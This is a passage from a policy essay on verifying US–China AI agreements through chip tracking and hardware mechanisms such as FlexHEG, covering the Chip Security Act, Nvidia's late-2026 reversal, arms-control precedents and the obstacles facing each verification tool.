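|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 29% |
| 18 | 75% | 50% |
| 27 | 88% | 65% |
| 36 | 94% | 75% |
| 48 | 98% | 84% |

Slower growth is plausible. Epoch AI finds quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since, with hints of a further slowdown that aren't statistically significant. The actual shares also lag these slightly because chips take time to install after delivery.

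Ansari sets aside four years after development for controls that count a chip's operations to become widespread enough. At current growth, the controls would cover 84% of capacity after two years and nearly all of it after four. How long deployment takes therefore depends on how much uncovered capacity a treaty can allow.

For a strict limit, the share of computing power without the feature is misleading. After 36 months, the remaining 6% would still include every old chip that hadn't broken, or about 40 million H100-equivalents if the feature became standard today. Old chips also stay useful for years. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip was still training frontier models 3.9 years after its release. The decline in the share also depends on continued growth in computing power, so a treaty that capped chip production would slow or stop it.

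Retrofits, meaning equipment added to chips already in service, are the only way to shrink the old stock without scrapping it. Retrofitting half of the old chips within 18 months would raise coverage at that point from 75% to about 88%. The labour is manageable, since 20 million chips in servers of eight, at two hours a server, would take 2,500 technicians working full-time for a year. Access to the buildings and the supply of parts would probably delay the work more than a shortage of technicians.

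Delay quickly increases the amount of hardware to retrofit. Starting from 40 million H100-equivalents, the stock would reach about 320 million by month 27, when a project on the 39-month schedule begins its roll-out. The project that finishes at month 35 begins its roll-out at month 23, when the stock would be about 235 million. Starting four months earlier leaves about 85 million fewer H100-equivalents to retrofit, which saves about $850 million even at $10 each.

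### Work that has to start early

Scher and Thiergart asked which mechanisms governments could set up quickly once they wanted to, and which need years of preparation. They list six that need years.

| Mechanism | Why it can't wait | Time they expect |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Engineers have to design and test it, then fit it or replace chips | 1 to 3 years as an add-on; 2 to 5 years in new chips, including replacement of the stock |
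| A data centre that rivals both trust | Any supplier could have put a back door in the hardware | Possibly years of joint work |
| Tracking and concentrating existing chips | Older chips have no secure way to report where they are | No figure; start now |
| Tracking and concentrating the chip supply chain | Many checks fail if a state can make chips in secret | No figure; start early |
| Chips that can only run models, not train them | They must stay useless for training as methods improve | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
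| Protecting model weights from theft | Nobody can monitor a stolen copy | Possibly many years |

AI could shorten the design work for FlexHEG and the special chips, but it can't make up for a late start on tracking or weight security. A record of who bought a chip in 2024 gets harder to reconstruct each time someone resells the chip, and better security can't undo an earlier theft of weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives and cheap shared computing to persuade universities and small companies to keep their chips in large data centres. These measures need funding but no new technology.

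They are doubtful about the chips that can't train. Some existing chips for running models lack operations that training requires, but a capable state could approximate those operations or do them on other chips. Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI built to run language models, is flexible enough that OpenAI's engineers have also used it to play the video game Doom and simulate fluids.

### A consortium, testbeds and prizes

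IFP says that even optimistic counts find barely 50 people in the world working on technical verification. Petrie and Aarne's version of FlexHEG would take 42 to 92 person-years, or about one to two years if all 50 worked on it. Hiring 100 more people would add about as much output as AI that tripled the output of the current 50.

As a remedy, IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set targets and dates, award grants, and advise diplomats on what the technology can check.

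The consortium would also set up testbeds, which are shared machines that teams may take apart and break. IFP considers access to hardware a major bottleneck, because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. Faster design makes this bottleneck worse, because it produces more designs that need machines for testing.

IFP proposes small prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as telling what a chip is doing from its power use or speeding up cryptographic proofs. It also proposes a larger contest in which each team would get a cluster of up to about 1,000 H100s, drawing less than a megawatt, and sign mock treaties with the other teams. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being noticed or for proving that another team cheated. The contest would show how verification tools perform against opponents who are paid to beat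 them, which is evidence the research mostly lacks. It would also cover part of the testing period, the stage that AI shortens least.

The next step would be a pilot data centre with all the parts working together, which intelligence agencies would try to fool. IFP also wants a DARPA research programme modelled on Project Vela, which the agency ran to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. IFP accepts that governments may want a deal before the equipment exists, and expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking in that case.

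IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* estimates that a mature FlexHEG prototype would cost about $30 million over three years, after which industry would take over. A four-month delay could add $850 million to the cost of retrofits, about 28 times as much. The essay argues that companies won't develop it in time on their own, and that the data centres built over the next few years will hold most future AI hardware.

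### The case for waiting

Waiting makes most sense for work that consists almost entirely of thought. Suppose a problem in the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs would take people ten years, and in two years an AI will be able to do such work ten times as fast. A team that starts now would finish only 2.4 months sooner than one that waits, at the cost of two years of salaries. Something like this has already happened with software proofs, where anyone who began a proof like xv6's by hand in 2024 would have done better to spend the time on something else.

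Later designs may also be better. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI assistance made Jalapeño's two main kinds of calculating unit 8% and 10% smaller. For a security chip, catching flaws before tape-out, while they are still cheap to fix, matters more than making it smaller. The agents that Park and colleagues tested missed most of the planted flaws that exposed keys, but a stronger AI might catch them.

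The most serious reason to wait is the risk of locking in weak hardware. Petrie's off-switches check licences with an elliptic-curve method, the kind that prompted the NSA's December warning. A manufacturer that had rushed those circuits into production would now have chips whose licences somebody might soon be able to forge.

That is a reason to delay tape-out but not design. In the example where AI arrives at month 12, the team that starts now finishes its design at month 14, so the new AI can review everything before the factory makes any chips. IFP's essay also recommends firmware that its makers can update securely after installation, which leaves less to get right in the chip itself. Specifications, testbeds, chip registers and FPGA prototypes are easy to revise, so starting them early risks little. Wiring a regulator's key into millions of chips is hard to undo, so waiting a few months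 for better cryptography first could be well worth it.

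## Is the main obstacle political will or technical readiness?

A finished verification tool has no effect until someone is required to use it. Americans have argued since May 2025 about whether to require location checks on exported AI chips, and Nvidia has had working software to do this for the past year. That makes chip tracking a useful test of what holds verification back, although location is the easiest thing to verify.

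### The Chip Security Act

On 15 May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to include a way to verify a chip's location before exporting it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of them was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. He told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it, and independent experts agreed.

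Foster had also wanted chips that would not start without a licence, but CSIS notes that the draft avoided compulsory off-switches and postponed more invasive mechanisms until after a feasibility study. The White House supported the general idea in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

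That same month, chip industry trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking rules and to hold a full technical review before legislating. They also wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because companies would not deploy the checks worldwide without a law, and the trade groups opposed a law without worldwide deployment. Demanding proof first makes sense for circuits that nobody can change after manufacture, but less so for software, which the maker can correct.

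Cost was a weak objection too. IAPS estimated that a worldwide scheme might need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, Transformer reports. That is more than the software would cost, but even the higher figure is only the price of about 250 to 350 smuggled chips. Rented cloud servers were enough for the demonstration on H100s.

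The original bill gave the government 180 days to implement the checks. Had Congress passed it the day it was introduced, the deadline would have been 11 November 2025, about a month before Nvidia confirmed that it had location software. Nvidia built that software without a legal deadline, so 180 days was tight but not unreasonable. But in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

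The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously that month, but with much longer deadlines for everybody involved. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, compared the two versions. The last column of the table assumes that the bill becomes law in December 2026 with these deadlines unchanged.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
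| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Exporters must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| The government assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| The government requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also points out that the Secretary of Commerce chooses the mechanism, which could be pings or "periodic" on-site audits. Periodic audits need not be a surprise, and an expected audit would be easy to evade. A bill that passed unanimously could therefore produce a weak check if the Commerce Department picked the easiest option and took all the time allowed.

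A lack of political will is a realistic worry. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that President Trump approved action against those sales three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled it.

### Nvidia changes its position

Foster described Nvidia's view differently in an interview with MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. He said the company's representatives had told him privately that it could meet the bill's requirements. Their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

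One lawmaker's memory of a conversation is weak evidence, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. The company had announced Fleet Intelligence eleven months earlier and had told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked whether the software could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia didn't answer directly, but said the diversion of its products was "a drop in the bucket" next to the compute China already had.

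Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in Taiwan in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. But they help explain Nvidia's lack of interest in tracking, since a company that considers smuggling negligible has little reason to annoy its customers by checking on them. Transformer also reported that Nvidia worried about losing the trust of buyers abroad.

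Nvidia's position changed after a scandal. In autumn 2026, news organisations reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, was under investigation for smuggling them to China, and that Huang had had a relationship with one of its former executives. Megaspeed says verifiable evidence doesn't support the reports. Huang resigned on 12 November, the day Foster's interview appeared. By 30 November he was back in his job (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), and Nvidia had announced that Fleet Intelligence would be compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

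In the same announcement, Nvidia offered to work with Congress against smuggling and endorsed legislation to back the government's new rules on renting chips remotely. It also expressed confidence in Congress to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern", and how many. Bloomberg described this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Two months earlier, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

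On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for catching smugglers, a use Nvidia had declined to discuss in October. He had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also denied that Nvidia had ever sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

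Huang said under questioning that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Nvidia's staff, while inspecting Megaspeed's data centres, got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). An ordinary visit had turned up a warning sign six months before Nvidia confirmed its location software. Under the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, exporters would have to tell the government whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. If the government had chosen audits as the method, a customer's reluctance to open a box would probably have counted as a failed check.

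### The defence bill

Congress may soon make the decision for Nvidia. In July 2026, senators were reportedly planning to add three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act, which would cover chipmaking equipment.

The last important obstacle was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He backed the bills for the first time on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and would release the combined text within days. Congress has passed an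 NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the bills will probably become law. As of 5 December they have not, and the final wording could still change the deadlines or the choice of mechanism.

Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and prevent a chip from connecting until somebody had verified its licence. He described a similar idea to Reuters in May 2025. Petrie estimated in 2024 that licensing firmware would take three to six months to develop, so a regulator who had ordered it when Foster spoke to Reuters could probably have had a version to test by the end of 2025.

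### How much the delay shows

For location checks, political will was a bigger obstacle than technical readiness. Nvidia confirmed its software in December 2025 and announced the requirement at the end of November 2026. Nothing public suggests that a technical breakthrough in between led to the requirement. The publicly visible changes were a scandal, the threat of legislation and a chief executive about to face three days of hearings.

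The case also suggests that a working prototype won't create political will by itself. Developers had demonstrated location checks on H100s in 2025, and the industry kept calling them untested. But once there was political will, the prototype made a fast response possible. Nvidia could announce its requirement 18 days after Huang's resignation only because customers were already running the software. If engineers had been starting from a specification, the scandal might have faded before there was anything to install. Governments can't choose when a crisis happens, so they will use whatever tools are finished when one comes.

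The industry's doubts still deserve some weight. The association opposed a legal duty covering every advanced chip that American companies export, while Nvidia's requirement covers only one class of foreign customer. Public accounts don't make clear how well Fleet Intelligence would detect a customer who lies about location, and a product that works for cooperative owners might not catch determined cheats under a mandate. Still, the product shows that a mandate could have started in 2025 with cooperative owners, and that the software could have been tested against cheats without waiting for a law.

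Even a good location check would not end chip smuggling by itself, because someone has to act on the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would receive the reports, has very limited resources, according to Transformer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the chip curbs in November that "we just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*).

### Why location is an easy case

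Several things made chip tracking easier than treaty verification. The chips already contained keys, so Nvidia didn't have to redesign the hardware. Most smugglers can't extract a key from a chip. Nvidia made most of the relevant chips and answered to one government, which could threaten it with a law, and neither needed China's permission.

A treaty between the United States and China would have none of these advantages. Each government would check chips that its rival owns, guards and could take apart in a state laboratory, and an American law could not require Huawei's customers to install anything. The checks would also have to cover what the chips compute, and no product comparable to Fleet Intelligence exists for that.

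The Chip Security Act would also cover only exported chips. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to American companies, and much of it is in the United States. Rehman notes that one clause would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and suggests that such records could later help to verify a treaty. The records would be useful for tracking part of the stock outside the United States, but they would leave out the chips inside it, which are most of what China would want to count.

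So the year's delay doesn't show that politics is the main obstacle to everything else. Nobody can say how long governments would take to adopt a tamper-proof guarantee processor, because none exists.

### When missing technology weakens political will

People who emphasise technology respond to the story of chip tracking by arguing that political will depends partly on technology, because a government's willingness to sign an agreement depends on what it would have to reveal and whether it could detect cheating. A government may reject a limit it would otherwise welcome if the only way to check compliance is to let a rival's engineers read its code.

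Suppose a limit is worth *V* to a government if its rival obeys, and the government loses 30 if the rival secretly cheats. Let *q* be the chance of undetected cheating and *S* the harm from the secrets that inspection exposes. Signing is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*V* − 30*q* − *S* > 0, or equivalently if *V* > (30*q* + *S*)/(1 − *q*). The values of *q* and *S* below are only for illustration.

| How the two sides check | *q* | *S* | Smallest *V* that justifies signing |
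|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
| Foreign inspectors read the code | 0.05 | 12 | about 14 |
| A sealed machine reads it and gives one answer | 0.1 | 3 | about 7 |

In this example, the sealed machine catches slightly fewer cheats than the inspectors do, but a government needs to value the limit only half as much to sign. A government that values the limit at 10 will sign only if the machine exists. If a frightening accident raises that value to 25, it will sign without verification. A government that values the limit at 5 will not sign with any machine on the list. The main obstacle can therefore be political will for some governments and technical readiness for others, depending on how worried they are.

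Arms control offers examples of both political and technical obstacles. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Distant instruments couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Americans wanted at least seven visits a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where both countries kept testing for more than 25 years. Better seismology might have closed the four-visit gap between the two sides.

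In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which each could count by satellite. They didn't limit the number of warheads per missile, which satellites couldn't see, and both went on to add more. Similarly, an AI treaty that limited only large data centres, because satellites can see them, could push developers towards many small ones.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, is often used as a model for intrusive verification. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for most of the Cold War, but accepted them under Mikhail Gorbachev. No new monitoring technology caused the change. The Americans had asked for short-notice inspections anywhere, but dropped the demand when Moscow seemed ready to accept it, because they didn't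 want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American sites.

The two sides settled on a narrower arrangement, in which American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The X-ray machine that helped the Americans tell banned missiles from permitted ones was not working until 1990, more than a year after the treaty took effect, and it showed only part of each missile to protect secrets. In this case, the governments agreed first, relied on people at the start, and later added the equipment.

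That sequence would be harder to copy for AI. The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered completely, so one sighting of a banned missile would prove a violation. AI chips are legal and in regular use, so an inspector who sees one learns almost nothing about whether its owner is cheating. A treaty that required large groups of chips to be switched off would be closer to the INF model, but it would cost far more than scrapping missiles did.

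Better technology doesn't guarantee agreement either. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covers underground tests, has a worldwide monitoring network that has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it is still not in force. By the standard of 1963, the verification problem is largely solved, and the obstacle now is whether governments want the ban.

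### Two studies that disagree less than they seem to

Two of the main studies of AI verification appear to disagree about whether the main obstacle is politics or technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues find that governments could verify many agreements about AI without speculative technical advances. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they examined need years of research.

Both conclusions depend on how much access governments allow. Scher and Thiergart expect frightened governments to let inspectors in, which would let people start work while the research continues. Harack and colleagues expect governments to guard their secrets, and their optimism doesn't yet extend to checking what data centres compute.

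In the calculation above, *V* is high in the scenario Scher and Thiergart describe, and *S* is high in the one Harack and colleagues describe. A shock could move the United States from the second scenario to the first within weeks. But a treaty needs both the United States and China, and it is harder to imagine both making that move in the same few weeks.

The two teams would agree on the advice for today, because both kinds of preparation can begin without knowing whether governments will become frightened enough to act. If they do, verifiers will need trained inspectors, a list of chips and agreed procedures. If they don't, verifiers will need sealed machines and trusted chips to persuade reluctant governments.

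### What the United States and China have said to each other

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development, and little practice at making one. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check whether the other keeps that promise, but this does them little harm because neither wants to hand that decision to AI.

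Trump and Xi have continued to meet. When they met in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with China, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes. In November, Trump took Lutnick to China while Congress was moving to tighten the chip curbs. On both occasions, the argument in Washington was about which chips China may have, not what either country may do with its own.

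China has objected to the American bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, said in July that Beijing would "firmly reject" negative content about China in the defence bill and warned of damage to global supply chains. Chinese officials had also questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, apparently in response to the tracking proposals. Nvidia replied that the chips had no kill switches or back doors.

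This history could make treaty verification harder. American politicians have presented location checks as a way to keep technology from China, so Chinese officials have some reason to see any control inside a chip as an American weapon. If the defence bill passes, the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China would last at least 18 months, giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. Only Chinese firms could equip those chips with trustworthy reporting. A treaty would then need two sets of controls, one from each country's chip industry, each designed so that the other side could examine it.

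The scandal also produced the wrong kind of political will for a treaty. At the hearing, Scott described a global race for AI and said that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, agreed that China's military should not get American AI, but she also wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home. The two senators can vote for the same tracking bill, but only the domestic limits Warren wants resemble something China might accept in return for limits of its own.

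Still, landmark servers, procedures for replacing failed chips, and inspectors who know how to trace a serial number would be useful for both export checks and treaty checks. The United States could also offer to track some chips at home on the same terms, which would cost little and would show Beijing that the tools can monitor either country.

### Which obstacle comes first for each tool

A lack of "political will" can mean at least two things. A government may be unwilling to regulate its own companies, as the United States was with chip tracking, or two rivals may be unable to agree on access. Gaps in "technical readiness" also differ, since some tools are missing because nobody has paid for them and others because nobody knows how to make them. The table lists the first obstacle a government would meet if it tried to introduce each tool today.

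| Tool | First obstacle | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Domestic will | A law with a short deadline, and staff to follow up leads |
| Licensing firmware against smugglers | Domestic will | A regulator to issue licences, and a chip maker told to accept them |
| Declarations and inspections of known sites | Agreement between rivals | Permission for foreign inspectors to enter |
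| A register of new chips | Agreement between rivals | Access to factory records in several countries, including China |
| Network taps and sensors | Money | A team to build them and another to attack them |
| FlexHEG | Money, then technology | A funded prototype, then an enclosure that survives a state laboratory |
| Location checks and attestation against a state | Technology | Keys that the chip's owner can't extract |
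| Search for small hidden sites | Technology | A reliable sign that distinguishes them from ordinary buildings |
| Re-running in a trusted cluster | Technology | Computers that both sides believe are free of back doors |
| AI inspectors | Technology | Evidence that they catch code written to fool them |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole run | Technology | Proofs about 110,000 times faster |

The classification of some obstacles is debatable. Two governments that agreed on generous access could use inspections to avoid several of the technical problems, while a government with no interest in a treaty would never encounter any of them. The trusted cluster might also belong under money, because nobody has made a serious joint attempt to build one, though more money could only help, not ensure, that two suspicious governments believe the result.

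The strongest evidence for the view that political will is the main obstacle comes from tools held up by a lack of funding. IFP estimates that a mature FlexHEG prototype would cost $30 million, the price of roughly 600 to 830 smuggled chips. A government could spend that without a treaty or a rival's agreement, so failing to fund the prototype would reflect a lack of political will rather than technical limits.

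Nearly all the tools that are not yet technically ready are meant to work against a state that owns the chips and wants to cheat. More political will would help by paying for laboratories and experts, but it would not make keys impossible to extract by a chosen date. A government could still sign an agreement in the meantime if it accepted limits that existing tools can check. The agreement would set a compute threshold high enough that forbidden runs need large sites, let inspectors into those sites, and lower the threshold only as the equipment improved.
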